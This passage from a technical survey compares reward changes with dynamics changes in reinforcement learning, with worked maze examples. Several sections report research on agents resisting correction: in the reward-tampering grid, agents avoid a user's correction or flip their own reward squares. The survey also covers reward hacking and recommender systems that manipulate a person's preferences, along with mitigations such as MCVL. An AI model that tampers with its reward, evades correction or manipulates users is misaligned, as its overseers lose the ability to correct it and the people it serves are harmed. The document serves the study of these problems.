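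Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, explain what goes wrong. The usual proof lets the model misplace a fresh share δ of the full probability at every step, so after 100 steps at δ = 0.01 it would have misplaced all of it. Lobel and Parr instead track how much the true and predicted distributions still overlap. At least a share 1 − δ of the overlap survives each step, so after 100 steps at least 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent, remains. Their limit is

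value error ≤ 1/(1−γ) − (1−ε)/(1−γ(1−δ))

The transition error, written as a sum of absolute differences, is 2δ. With accurate rewards, γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the newer bound gives 100 − 1/0.0199 = 49.75, about half the older figure. With accurate transitions, it reduces to ε/(1−γ), so the reward part of the older lemma needed no improvement.

No smaller limit is possible, because a simple example reaches this one. An agent that discounts at 0.99 stays forever in a state that gives a reward of 1 per step, which is worth 100. Its model wrongly predicts a 1 per cent chance at every step of falling into a dead end with no reward. The discounting already has the same effect as a 1 per cent chance at every step that the run ends. The model's error roughly doubles that chance, which roughly halves the predicted value, to 50.25.

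The table gives the largest possible cost of each error when its size is 0.01.

| γ | Largest possible value | Reward error | Transition error, older limit | Transition error, tight limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.83 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 1 | 99 | 49.75 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 10 | 9,990 | 909 |

The loss from the reward error is always at most 1 per cent of the largest possible value. The loss from the transition error can reach 8 per cent at γ = 0.9 and 91 per cent at γ = 0.999. It therefore grows with roughly the square of the horizon only while it is small, then levels off because it cannot exceed the largest possible value.

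These limits compare the value of one policy under two sets of conditions. An agent that plans with a wrong model may also choose the wrong policy. Lobel and Parr show that the agent then loses at most twice the value error, because the model's estimate may be too low for the best policy and too high for the one the agent picks.

### Errors that reverse a ranking

A model can predict values badly and still lead the agent to the right choice, as long as it ranks policies correctly. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* therefore compares rankings instead of values. It calls two transition models exploitable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders with the reward function fixed. It takes its definition of reward hacking from a 2022 paper by Skalse and colleagues, in which two reward functions are hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders with the dynamics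 fixed.

In the maze, the original and swapped rewards are hackable because they disagree about whether to go to B or C. The original and swapped destinations are exploitable for the same reason. Here, both terms describe a disagreement that exists whether or not any agent finds it, although they usually refer to something an agent does, such as finding a trick that scores well.

The paper proves that such disagreements are almost unavoidable when the agent has a rich set of policies to choose from, meaning a set that includes some policy together with every slight variation of its probabilities. The two exceptions are when one of the reward functions or models gives every policy the same value, and when the two rank all policies identically.

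The proof relies on a policy's value changing smoothly with its action probabilities. At any policy, each of the two value functions has a direction in which it rises fastest. If the two directions differ, some small change to the policy raises one value and lowers the other, so the two functions rank the old and new policies in opposite orders. If the directions agree throughout even a small region, the formula for V implies that they agree everywhere, and the two rankings are identical.

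Skalse and colleagues proved the result for rewards using the fact that values are linear in the reward, so their proof doesn't carry over to dynamics. The new proof covers both because it varies the policy instead of the reward or the dynamics.

Limiting the agent to good policies doesn't help, since the theorem also applies to the set of all policies whose value is close to the best. It also applies to policies that are almost deterministic. But it guarantees only that a reversed pair exists, and the two policies may differ so little in value that choosing the wrong one hardly matters.

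### From exploitation to hacking, but not always back

The paper also shows that every case of exploitation yields a case of hacking. If policy A is better than policy B under one transition model but worse under another, subtracting A's discounted visits from B's under the first model gives a new reward function. With that reward, B is better than A under the first model, so the pair of old and new rewards is hackable.

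In the original maze, going to B is better than going to C. The new reward gives 1 for moving to C and 0.9 for leaving it, and −1 and −0.9 for the same steps through B. The route through C is then worth 1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 1.81 and the route through B is worth −1.81. This reward reverses one chosen pair of policies, and it needn't resemble anything a designer would write. So the proof doesn't show that an agent with a faulty model would also exploit the rewards people actually use. (How fully a reward change can imitate a dynamics change is a separate question.)

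The paper's counterexample to the converse uses rewards that depend only on the action. One reward function gives 1 for pressing a red button, and the other gives 1 for pressing a blue button. The two functions rank the policies "always red" and "always blue" in opposite orders. But no change of dynamics can reverse the ranking under either function, because an agent that always presses the same button gets the same reward whichever states it visits.

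The example works for those two policies, but not for policies that press different buttons in different states. With such a policy, the agent's reward depends on which states it visits, so the dynamics matter again.

### When there are only a few policies

When the set of policies is finite, every reward function has a substitute that never reverses its ranking, doesn't copy that ranking exactly, and doesn't give all policies the same value. The substitute differs from the original by creating ties. If the original ranks three policies as best, middle and worst, the substitute may treat the lower two as equal.

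The proof gradually changes the original reward function into its negative, which reverses every ranking, and stops at the first tie between two policies. This works because the differences in value between policies change linearly along the path. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds the condition, missing from the original theorem, that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on a single line. If they do, all the differences reach zero at once, and the substitute reward gives every policy the same value.

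The same guarantee fails for transition models. The paper's counterexample has two states and two actions, with one rewarded action in each state. One policy always takes the rewarded action, another never does, and a third takes it in only one state. At γ = 0.9, the first policy is worth 10 and the second 0 under any dynamics. The third is worth between 0.5 and 9.5, depending on how often the agent is in that one state. The policies therefore rank the same under any dynamics, so no second transition model can differ from the first in the required way.

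This is weaker evidence against world models than it may seem, because the guarantee fails for the reason that no model can rank these three policies wrongly, even if its estimate for the third is off by 9. An error about the dynamics is therefore harmless to an agent choosing among them. The paper leaves open which finite sets of policies allow a second model that differs from the first without reversing the ranking of any pair.

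### The safe horizon

Since small reversals may not matter, the paper also defines a version with a tolerance, c. Two models count as exploitable only if each prefers its own policy by more than c. For that to happen, the value errors of the two policies must add up to more than 2c, so at least one must exceed c. Setting Lobel and Parr's limit equal to c gives the longest effective horizon at which this can't happen:

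H = ½ [ (1 + c) + √( (1 − c)² + 4c/δ ) ]

With a transition error of δ = 0.01 and a tolerance of c = 1, which is one step's full reward, the horizon is H = ½ (2 + √400) = 11. This corresponds to a discount factor of about 0.909. At that horizon, a policy that stays in a rewarding state is worth 11, and a policy with a 1 per cent chance of falling out of that state at each step is worth 10, so the gap equals the tolerance of 1.

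The same argument works for rewards. With a reward error of 0.01 and a tolerance of 1, the effective horizon can be as long as 1/0.01 = 100. Planning that far with an imperfect transition model and the same tolerance would require a transition error of about 0.0001, a hundredth of the reward error.

A simpler rule, √(c/δ), gives a slightly shorter safe horizon of 10 steps in this example. Beyond the safe horizon the guarantee no longer holds, but many models will still rank policies well.

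### Worst cases and ordinary cases

In the paper's own examples, the largest reversals are well below the limits. The paper compares pairs of transition models in an environment with three states at γ = 0.9. The models in one pair differ by 0.81 in total variation, and their largest reversal is 0.66 against a limit of 8.79. The models in another pair differ by only 0.64, but their largest reversal is 4.35 against a limit of 8.52. The larger error therefore does less harm here. A third pair differs by 0.14 and has no reversal. These few examples are small and constructed, and they cover a simple family of policies, so they don't show what is typical.

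In the formula for the dynamics error, the loss can vary so much because it depends on how much the states that the model confuses differ in value. The worst case of 49.75 at γ = 0.99 requires the agent to confuse a state worth 100 with one worth nothing at every step. If the confused states never differ in value by more than 1, a transition error of 0.01 causes a loss of at most 0.99, about the same as a reward error of 0.01. A walking robot that lands a centimetre from where it expected is usually in a state about as good as the one it predicted, but it may not be if it is at the edge of a cliff.

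Errors can also cancel, since a model may overestimate the value of some destinations and underestimate the value of others. But a planning agent picks the policy with the highest predicted value, so it tends to favour policies whose value the model overestimates. The model's error on the chosen policy can therefore be much larger than its average error over ordinary behaviour.

The simulation lemma bounds the return lost to an error of a given size, but it doesn't predict how large the errors will be. An error of 0.01 in a reward isn't necessarily as common, or as easy to avoid, as an error of 0.01 in a probability. A designer who forgets to penalise a harmful outcome may get the reward for that outcome completely wrong. If rewards are wrong by 1 at every step, the agent can lose all the return it could have earned, even with a perfect transition model.

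### Exploring before the reward is known

An agent can prepare for reward changes by learning the dynamics thoroughly. *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2020) studies an agent that explores without any reward and later receives a reward function. It must then find a policy close to the best one using only its recorded experience. Jin and colleagues proved that a single dataset is enough for any number of later reward functions, even ones chosen to be difficult.

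Their algorithm trains a separate policy to reach each state, using a temporary reward for arriving there. It collects data by running a random mixture of these policies, estimates the transition probabilities, and plans with whatever reward it is then given. It can ignore states that no policy is likely to reach, because they hardly affect any policy's value.

With S states, A actions and H steps per run, the algorithm needs on the order of H⁵S²A/ε² runs to come within ε of the best value, and no algorithm can do it with fewer than about H²S²A/ε². Learning to act well under one known reward takes about H²SA/ε² runs, so preparing for every reward takes at least about S times as many. The extra runs are needed because preparing for any reward requires estimating the probability of every possible next state, rather than just the next state's average value under one reward. In an environment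 with 100 states, preparing for every reward might take fewer runs than learning each reward separately once there are more than roughly a hundred rewards, ignoring constants and the algorithm's larger dependence on H.

*Adaptive Reward-Free Exploration* (2020) presents a more direct method for the same goal. Its algorithm chooses actions that reduce the error in the value estimates of every policy under every reward function.

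Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues add that learning the reward is usually not the main statistical difficulty, because data that cover all the important states and actions are enough to learn the reward as well as the dynamics. The agents in the LoCA experiments did have trouble learning a new reward, but they used neural networks and saw that reward in only one part of the environment. The theory assumes a table of states and data from all the important ones.

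Like relabelling a replay buffer, this works only while the dynamics stay fixed.

### When an adversary makes the changes

In another line of theory, an adversary can change the conditions before every run. The measure of performance is regret, the amount by which the agent's total result falls short of that of the best single policy chosen in hindsight. If regret grows more slowly than the number of runs, K, the agent's average shortfall per run approaches zero.

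Jin, Rouyer and colleagues (2023) recount in *No-Regret Online Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Losses and Transitions* that when only the rewards change, agents can keep their total regret over K runs to about √K. This holds even if the agent doesn't know the dynamics at first and sees only the rewards it receives. At that rate, quadrupling the number of runs halves the average regret per run.

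Tian, Wang and colleagues (2020) proved in *Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games* that when the transitions can change too, regret (the agent's total shortfall) over K runs of H steps can be as large as about √(2ᴴK), or K if that is smaller. With runs of 20 steps, an agent may need on the order of a million runs before its average shortfall per run starts to shrink.

The proof uses a task like a combination lock. At each step the agent is in one of two rooms, and only one of them is on the way to the reward. One fixed policy opens the lock every time, but an adversary randomly chooses the right room in every run, so the agent can't tell from the room it is in whether its last move was correct. It learns only from the reward at the end, which requires every move to be right, so it has to search through about 2ᴴ combinations. The location of the final reward also varies, but reward changes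 alone allow regret of about √K, so the changing transitions must be what makes the task so hard.

Schlisselberg, Lancewicki and Mansour (2026), in *Online Learning in MDPs with Partially Adversarial Transitions and Losses*, trace the difficulty of learning under changing transitions to visit counts. Many algorithms for changing rewards search for the best set of visit counts and assume that each policy has the same visit counts in every run. Changing the transitions violates that assumption, and it also changes the inverse matrix in the value-error formula.

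Schlisselberg and colleagues show that the exponential penalty disappears if the agent learns the full transition probabilities after each run, even if it still sees only the rewards it received. Finding a good policy is still computationally hard in general. *Online Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Adversarially Chosen Transition Probability Distributions* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Bartlett and Szepesvári, 2013) had earlier given a method whose regret grows with the square root of time, provided the dynamics satisfy an extra condition known as uniform mixing. The method is computationally efficient only when the agent is compared with a fairly small set of policies.

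Milder changes in the dynamics lead to less regret. Jin, Rouyer and colleagues designed an algorithm with regret of about √K + C, where K is the number of runs and C is how far the transitions depart in total from a fixed baseline. The algorithm works well if the changes are rare or small, but if even one state changes drastically in every run, C grows as fast as K.

Schlisselberg and colleagues handle that case by assuming that the transitions change at only a few steps of each run, such as when a message passes through one unreliable router. The regret then grows exponentially with the number of those steps, not with the length of the run. With two actions and two unreliable steps in a row, the factor 2²⁰ in the 20-step example becomes 2³ = 8, though other factors grow with the number of states. They measure regret against policies that look only at the current state.

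An agent can have low regret without adapting. Suppose the rewards in the maze swap halfway through training. Always going to B is worth 9 before the swap and 3.6 after, an average of 6.3, and always going to C has the same average. An agent that goes to B throughout therefore has no regret, although it should have switched to C. Other researchers compare the agent with the best sequence of policies, a harder standard that would count this failure.

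## Can a reward change be rewritten as a dynamics change?

Any reward change can be rewritten as a dynamics change by making the reward's parameters part of the state. The reward function then stays fixed, and what used to be a reward change becomes a move from one state to another. The distinction is still more than a choice of notation, because the new description needs assumptions about what the agent can observe, what it can influence, and which reward should count, and those assumptions can completely change what the agent does.

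### A switch in the maze

Suppose the original maze has a switch with two settings. On "old", X gives 10 and Y gives 4, as before. On "new", the two rewards swap. If we count the switch as part of the state, the maze has ten states instead of five, such as "at A, switch on old" and "at A, switch on new". A single fixed reward function covers all ten, and swapping the rewards moves the agent from the five "old" states to the five "new" ones.

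The same construction works for any set of reward functions. Give each one a label θ, write it as R_θ, and let the new state be the pair (s,θ):

R((s,θ), a, (s′,θ′)) = R_θ(s,a,s′)

T(s′,θ′|s,θ,a) = T(s′|s,a) · P(θ′|s,θ,a)

The first line looks up the current reward function. The second multiplies the old dynamics by the probability that the label changes. If someone flips the switch only between runs, even these transition probabilities stay the same, and only the starting state changes. Going to B is always worth 9 when the switch is set to old and 3.6 when it is set to new.

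But dynamics changes can be rewritten the same way. A second switch could determine whether B leads to X or to Y, and the larger transition function would again stay fixed. The rewriting moves both kinds of change into the state, so it doesn't show that reward changes are really dynamics changes. The two switches still do different things, because one map of the maze works for both settings of the payments switch, while each setting of the destinations switch requires its own map.

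### What the agent has to know

An agent that trained only with the switch set to "old" has visited five of the ten states. In the new description, its values are still correct for those five states, so they aren't stale, but it has no values for the other five. The new description doesn't help the agent, which still needs new experience or a correct model before it can act well.

The agent may also be unable to see the switch. If it assigns probability q to the switch being on new, going to B is worth 9 − 5.4q and going to C is worth 3.6 + 5.4q. It should go to C instead of B once q exceeds 0.5, but it needs some evidence to raise q that far.

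The larger problem also needs a probability for each change of the switch, which the original maze didn't have. Suppose the switch is set to old and has a 10 per cent chance of flipping just after the agent leaves A. Going to B is then worth 0.9 × (0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4) = 8.46, and going to C is worth 4.14. A planning agent that knows about the switch therefore calculates different values from one that doesn't, even before the switch flips.

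### When the agent can influence its reward

Once the switch is part of the state, the agent's actions may be able to change it. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues study this case in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2021). In their model, the reward function has a parameter that can change at every step. Its next value depends on its current value, the state, the agent's action, and a fixed parameter that represents what the designers really want. The model therefore covers both corrections by a user and interference by the agent.

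The example is a small grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds, but the initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. If the agent walks past the user, the user corrects the mistake. Two other squares let the agent flip the reward for rocks and the reward for diamonds between −1 and +1.

Everitt and colleagues count it as tampering if the agent flips these rewards or walks around the user to avoid the correction. They point out that identifying tampering requires specifying, in addition to an ordinary MDP, which part of the environment is the reward function and how it is supposed to change. The rewriting removes this information because it treats the reward parameter like any other part of the state.

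### Three agents with the same choice

Everitt and colleagues compare three kinds of agent. A small extension of the maze shows how they differ. The agent starts in a hall before A, with X giving 10 and Y giving 4, and it can reach A in three ways:

- The direct route takes one step and passes the designers, who swap the payments.
- A detour takes two steps and avoids the designers, so the payments stay the same.
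- Another two-step route also avoids the designers but passes a dial, which the agent turns on its way so that Y gives 100.

At A, the agent uses the current reward function to choose between B and C. The table shows how much reward each agent expects from each route while still in the hall.

| Route to A | Agent that counts the reward it will receive | Agent that uses its present reward and foresees the change | Agent that uses its present reward and ignores the change |
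|---|---|---|---|
| Past the designers | 8.1 | 3.2 | 8.1 |
| Detour | 7.3 | 7.3 | 7.3 |
| Past the dial | 72.9 | 2.9 | 7.3 |

The first is a standard reinforcement learning agent, which maximizes whatever reward it will later receive and will influence the reward function to do so. It goes past the dial and then to Y, because 100 discounted over three steps is 72.9. In the grid, it sets the rewards for rocks and diamonds to +1 and collects both.

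The second agent judges every future by its present reward function, but foresees that its later self will follow a different one. If it passes the designers, its later self will go to Y, which is worth only 4 under the present function, so it takes the detour. It has no use for the dial, but it has a reason to protect its reward function from change. In the grid, it leaves the reward squares alone and avoids the user.

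The third agent also judges by its current reward function, but it plans as if that function would guide all its later choices. It expects to end at X whichever way it goes, so it takes the shortest route, past the designers. At A, it finds that the rewards have swapped and goes to Y. It has no reason to seek or prevent a change in its reward function. In the grid, it neither avoids the user nor steps on the reward squares to change them.

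All three agents face the same states, actions and transition probabilities. They differ in which reward function they use to evaluate the future and in how they predict their own later behaviour. These differences matter for claims that agents resist correction.

The results for the second and third agents assume that the reward function doesn't directly affect the rest of the world, for example by being visible to others. If others could see it, an agent might change it to convince them that the agent will cooperate. The results also assume that the reward for a state depends only on that state and the reward function used to judge it. For the second agent, the reward function must also carry no information about how the environment works, since the agent might otherwise change it to learn from the user's reaction. Even when these assumptions hold, the third agent may get itself into a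 position from which it can't achieve the next goal its designers give it.

Some existing algorithms may already resemble these agents. Everitt and colleagues cite analyses suggesting that Q-learning may naturally ignore later changes, while some variants of Sarsa account for them. This fits how they learn, since Sarsa, unlike Q-learning, updates towards the value of the next action the agent actually takes.

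Earlier papers also made this comparison. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) proves that an agent that rates possible changes to itself by its current utility function won't choose to change that function, assuming it modifies itself only when it expects a strict improvement. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) similarly divides agents into three types: "hedonistic", "realistic" and "ignorant". The hedonistic agent judges an action by the utility function it will have afterwards, while the other two use the one they have now.

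The agent can also treat the reward parameter as a hidden constant that it can't influence, and the designers' corrections as evidence about that constant. When the designers swap the payments, this agent concludes that Y was worth 10 all along. Under assumptions like those above, Everitt and colleagues show that the agent's only reason to influence the evidence is to make it more informative. That is usually desirable, but the agent might interrogate its user by force. It might also ignore a correction if its assumptions about how people give feedback are wrong.

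### When a person's preferences change

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), Carroll, Foote and colleagues define a dynamic-reward MDP in which the reward parameter θ stands for everything about a person's state of mind that affects how they judge an outcome. The transition function gives the next state and the next θ together, as in the rewritten maze. But the model keeps all the reward functions separate, so any of them can evaluate any step.

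Carroll and colleagues say that adding θ to the state doesn't settle which reward function to use for evaluation. The maze with the switch uses the one in force at each step. Carroll and colleagues call this objective real-time reward and argue that it can give a system a reason to change people.

In their example, a recommender system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which would turn him into a believer. The first showing is worth −100 by Bob's original preferences, but each later showing is worth 100 by his new preferences. If a run lasts more than two steps, the system that maximizes real-time reward always shows him conspiracy theories.

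Judging everything by Bob's initial preferences avoids this if he starts as a sceptic. But if he starts as a believer, the best policy under this objective is to keep him one and win him back if he changes his mind. The objective can also favour changing people. In another example, Derek dreams of being a poet but would hate the life. A system that serves his initial preferences encourages him to become one, and afterwards he rates every step at −10.

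Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, including these two, and find that each either risks undesirable influence or is too cautious. The most cautious objective allows a policy only if it scores at least as high as doing nothing under every reward function the person could come to have. In Bob's case, doing nothing is the only policy that meets this condition.

We may not be able to determine the right objective from the mathematics alone. Carroll and colleagues point out that a different story about the same states and numbers can make the influence look desirable. For example, education also changes what people value, and many are later glad of it. Their examples are deliberately simple and assume we know how a person's preferences would change, which we usually don't.

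### Screening new experience with the present reward

Everitt and colleagues left the practical algorithms to later work. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) introduces one, MCVL, in which an agent uses its current reward predictor and value estimates to decide whether to learn from a new experience.

The agent first trains on experience in which nobody exploits a flaw in the reward. Later, when a reward differs noticeably from what it predicted, the agent makes two copies of itself. One trains with the new record in its replay buffer and the other without it, for the same number of steps. The agent then simulates both copies' policies and scores them with its current estimates. It keeps the record only if the copy that trained on it scores at least as well as the other. Otherwise it discards the record and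 starts a new run.

One test uses a version of the rocks and diamonds grid where a diamond gives +1, a rock gives −1, and a switch changes the reward for a rock to +10. A copy of the agent that learns from the +10 starts collecting rocks. The agent's current predictor still gives each rock −1, so the copy scores badly and the agent rejects the record.

Opryshko and colleagues tested the method in four grid worlds and three simulated robot tasks, with ten runs each. The ordinary algorithms learned to exploit the flaws. Agents trained with MCVL did about as well as those trained on the true reward. In the robot tasks they also did much better than policies frozen after the initial training, so the method did not work merely by preventing further learning.

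When the researchers froze the reward predictor and removed the screening, agents still matched those trained on the true reward in five of the seven tasks. Screening mattered where the frozen predictor contained errors. Without the initial training, MCVL did no better than the ordinary algorithm.

MCVL also relies on knowing the dynamics. Most tests used the true dynamics to score the two copies, though a learned model worked in one small grid. In another grid, the agent had to water tomatoes, and standing on a bucket made every square look like a watered tomato. MCVL avoided exploiting the bucket only when its transition model tracked the real tomatoes. On the robot tasks, training took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long as usual.

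Opryshko and colleagues prove that if the agent's scores are within ε of the true values, accepting a record leaves the resulting policy at most 2ε worse than rejecting it would have. The bound covers one record at a time, so small losses could add up.

The screening rule can also reject a legitimate reward change. Suppose the designers swap the rewards in the maze. One copy of the agent learns from the record that leaving C gives 10, and comes to prefer C. But the agent currently values C at 3.6 and B at 9, so it discards the record. MCVL did accept an unexpected reward of +5 in a test where collecting it didn't interfere with the task. The method protects the agent's current objective, which is useful only if that objective is right.

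### Correcting the reward for changed dynamics

The translation also has a useful counterpart in the other direction. Suppose an agent can practise cheaply in a simulator, the source, but has to work in the real world, the target. Both have the same reward function but different dynamics. Eysenbach, Chaudhari and colleagues (2020), in *Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning*, leave the simulator as it is and add a correction to the reward:

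Δr(s,a,s′) = log T_target(s′|s,a) − log T_source(s′|s,a)

The correction is zero for a step that is equally likely in the simulator and in reality, and it is a penalty for a step that is likely in the simulator but unlikely in reality. To compute it, the method trains two classifiers to predict whether a step came from the simulator or from reality. One takes the whole step as input, and the other takes everything except the next state. The correction is the difference between their log-odds, so the method doesn't need to learn either set of probabilities.

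For example, suppose B leads to X in 99.9 per cent of simulated runs and to an empty room in the rest, while in reality these percentages are reversed. C leads to Y in both simulation and reality. The correction for going from B to X is log(0.001/0.999), or about −6.9, so the average corrected reward for leaving B falls to about 3.1. The agent gets 4 for leaving C, so it now correctly prefers C. This works only if the penalty is large enough compared with the rewards. If the percentages are 99 and 1 instead, the average corrected reward for leaving B is still about 5.4, and the agent wrongly prefers B.

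The correction fails after the original destination swap. The simulator always sends the agent from B to X, which never happens in reality, so the correction is minus infinity. The same happens at C. The simulated agent also never sees B lead to Y. Eysenbach and colleagues therefore assume that every step possible in the target is also possible in the source. They say the method's main limitation is that the source dynamics must be sufficiently random, though designers can often add noise.

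The correction can fail even when transitions are random. Suppose B leads to X 80 per cent of the time in the simulator and 20 per cent in reality, and otherwise to Y, while the probabilities are reversed for C. Before the correction, leaving B is worth 8.8 in the simulator and leaving C is worth 5.2. In reality the two values are swapped. The correction lowers both simulated values by about 0.83, to 7.97 and 4.37, so the agent still prefers B.

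This happens because the average correction for an action can never be positive. It equals minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the simulator's probabilities are from the real ones. The correction can discourage actions that work differently in reality, but on average it can't raise the reward for an action that works better there. The guarantee in *Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning* therefore assumes that the best real-world policy gets about as much reward in the simulator as in reality, which is false in this example.

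The experiments mostly suited the method, since the agents could complete the tasks in several ways. In three of them, simulated robots practised with working joints and then acted with one joint disabled. In the fourth, an obstacle in the target blocked one direction of travel. On three of the four tasks, the method matched or beat an agent trained directly in the target, while using 5 to 10 times less experience there. The method worked on the obstacle task even though that task didn't fully satisfy the condition about possible steps.

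In another experiment, a simulated humanoid received no task reward. Its practice runs always lasted 300 steps, but target runs ended when it fell. It learned to stay standing for nearly the whole run from the correction alone.

This translation is more practical than the one in the earlier proof, which turned every case of model exploitation into reward hacking, because it gives the agent a reward it can train on. But the corrected reward contains transition probabilities, so it will be out of date if the real dynamics change again.

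### When a learned reward contains some value

Information about the dynamics can also get into a reward by accident. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, examine rewards learned from people's choices. Someone may choose vegetables over ice cream because they like the taste, or because they expect to be healthier later. In the second case, the choice depends on the value of what follows, and so on the person's beliefs about the dynamics. A system that attributes the choice to immediate reward will learn a mixture of the two:

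r̂ = (1−β)r + βV

Here r is the true reward, V is the value under the best policy, and β is the share of value in the learned reward r̂. Marklund and colleagues also allow r̂ to be shifted or rescaled. They measure success by the average undiscounted reward per step over an endless run.

Their example has three states. In the waiting state, the agent gets no reward and has only a small probability ε per step of moving to the intermediate state. There it gets a reward of −1 and can either stay or move on to the goal. The goal gives a large reward M, after which the agent returns to the waiting state. The best policy is always to move on from the intermediate state.

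Suppose M is 100 and ε is 0.01. One trip round takes 102 steps on average and earns 99, or about 0.97 per step. The value of the intermediate state is about 97 higher than that of the waiting state, because the goal comes next. If the learned reward contains 5 per cent value, it gives the intermediate state about 3.9 instead of −1. Staying there then earns about 3.9 per step in learned reward, while going round earns only about 1.0. So the agent stays and gets a true reward of −1 per step, the worst possible result. With these numbers, about 2 per cent value is enough to cause this failure.

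Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed share of value, however small, has this effect if M is large enough and ε small enough. They also prove that a common method of learning rewards can produce such a mixture. The method assumes that people compare clips of behaviour by the rewards within each clip. If people also consider where each clip ends, and each clip shows a single step from the same state, the learned reward equals the value function plus a constant.

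Unlike potential-based shaping, this learned reward gives the agent credit again for every step it stays in a promising state. The failure therefore requires a state with a high value but a low true reward that the agent can stay in or keep returning to. It also requires the goal to be hard to revisit. Marklund and colleagues expect similar problems in more complex environments, but their theorem covers only this example, and they say that real learned rewards are unlikely to fit their definition exactly. In the extended version, Marklund and colleagues (2025) cite Atari agents with highly shaped learned rewards as a possible case.

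In the maze, mixing a little value into the learned reward does no harm, because the agent passes through each corridor only once. Suppose the learned reward for entering a corridor is a share β of the corridor's original value, which was 10 for B and 4 for C, and the true rewards at X and Y are multiplied by 1−β. If the destinations then swap, the agent should go to C, but the learned reward still favours B if β is above about 0.47. The true rewards at X and Y are the same as before, but the learned reward is out of date because it includes a prediction about where B leads.

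## How can an observer tell which change made a policy inconsistent?

An observer can tell the two changes apart by checking separately where each action leads and how much reward each state gives. The agent's choices and values don't show which change happened, because they are the same whether the rewards or the destinations in the maze have swapped.

### Two errors to measure

Suppose the observer has a record of one trip through B after the change, and the agent's old transition model and reward predictor. The state prediction error is 1 minus the probability the model gave to the state that followed. The observer also compares the reward received with the reward predicted for the state the agent actually entered.

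| Leaving B | Payments swapped | Destinations swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted next state | X | X |
| Actual next state | X | Y |
| State prediction error | 0 | 1 |
| Reward predicted for the state entered | 10 | 4 |
| Reward received | 4 | 4 |
| Reward error for that state | −6 | 0 |

The comparison must use the state the agent entered. If the observer instead compares the 4 with the 10 that the agent expected when it left B, the error is −6 in both cases.

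A single trip is enough only if the maze has no randomness. If B normally leads to X 80 per cent of the time and to Y otherwise, one trip to Y proves little. But if those odds still held, the chance of seven or more trips out of ten ending at Y would be less than one in a thousand.

The observer also has to identify the states correctly. Suppose someone swaps the signs on X and Y and changes nothing else. An observer who relies on the signs records that B led to "Y" and gave a reward of 10, so the state error is 1 and the reward error is +6. Both the dynamics and the reward seem to have changed, although neither has.

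An observer who can't see the underlying states can also miss real changes. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, give an example in which an agent starts on the left 70 per cent of the time and its camera shows the correct side. Later it starts on the left only 30 per cent of the time, but the camera image is now mirrored, so it still shows "left" 70 per cent of the time. They point out that such changes can seem to cancel out when part of the record is missing, but can't do so in a complete record of states and observations. They regard identifying an unknown cause from observed data as an open problem.

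### When the agent has no model

A Q-learning agent computes only the error that drives its updates, and after either swap, that error is −6 when the agent leaves B. For agents trained with an entropy bonus, *Tracking Drift* (2026) bounds how far action values can move by adding the two kinds of change together, much as the simulation lemma does. With γ = 0.9 and a largest value of 10, a reward change of 0.9 and a transition change of 0.1 give the same bound, so an observer can't identify the cause of a value change from its size.

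*Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes methods that monitor a moving average of the reward, and another that tests whether the best action values have stayed constant. These methods can detect a change, but their results would not distinguish between the two swaps in the maze.

Even if the agent has no model, the observer can compare old and new records of its experience. If an old record shows B leading to X with a reward of 10 and a new one shows B leading to X with a reward of 4, the reward has changed. If the new record instead shows B leading to Y with a reward of 4, the dynamics have changed. An old record of entering Y with a reward of 4 would confirm that the reward there is the same. Without old records, the observer needs another source for what used to happen, such as the designers' original specification.

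### Separate error signals in the brain

Gläscher, Daw and colleagues (2010), in *States versus Rewards*, looked for both kinds of error in people. They recruited 20 students and analysed data from 18, excluding two who earned no more than someone choosing at random might. In each trial, participants made two left-or-right choices and ended at one of three pictures, worth 0, 10 or 25 cents. Abstract pictures marked the stages, and the next picture depended partly on chance. The first choice, for example, led to one of two pictures with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3.

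For the first 80 trials, the researchers told participants which buttons to press and paid them nothing. Participants could learn where each choice led, but there were no rewards to cause a reward error. The researchers then explained the payments and let participants choose freely for another 80 trials. They scanned participants' brains in both sessions.

On the first free trial, 13 of the 18 participants made the better opening choice, which suggests that they had learned the transitions without reward. Activity in the intraparietal sulcus and lateral prefrontal cortex rose with the state prediction error, while activity in the ventral striatum rose with the reward prediction error. The state signal also appeared during the unpaid session. Participants with a stronger signal in the right intraparietal sulcus during that session tended to choose better at the start of the paid one (r = 0.57).

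General surprise could explain some of this. State errors accounted for activity in the intraparietal sulcus better than the size of the reward error did, but Gläscher and colleagues say their design can't definitively rule out attention as an explanation.

Their reward error was also the model-free kind, which includes the stored value of the next state. If the two moves at A in the maze swapped effects, an agent that chose "to B" and arrived at C would have an error of 0.9 × 4 − 9 = −5.4, even though no reward had changed. A signal like the one in the ventral striatum therefore isn't enough by itself to identify a reward change.

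The experiment doesn't test whether people use these signals to diagnose a change, because the transition probabilities stayed the same throughout. Diagnosing a change this way could take many trials. Even a perfect model of the first choice would have an average state error of 0.42, because the outcomes are random. If the two probabilities swapped, the average would rise only to 0.58.

### Testing rewards and transitions separately

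Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (2026), in *DARLING*, present a method that tests for both changes without learning a model. It works alongside an ordinary learning algorithm:

1. In most runs, the ordinary algorithm acts and learns as usual.
2. At regular intervals, the agent makes a probing run with random actions. The method uses these records only to detect changes.
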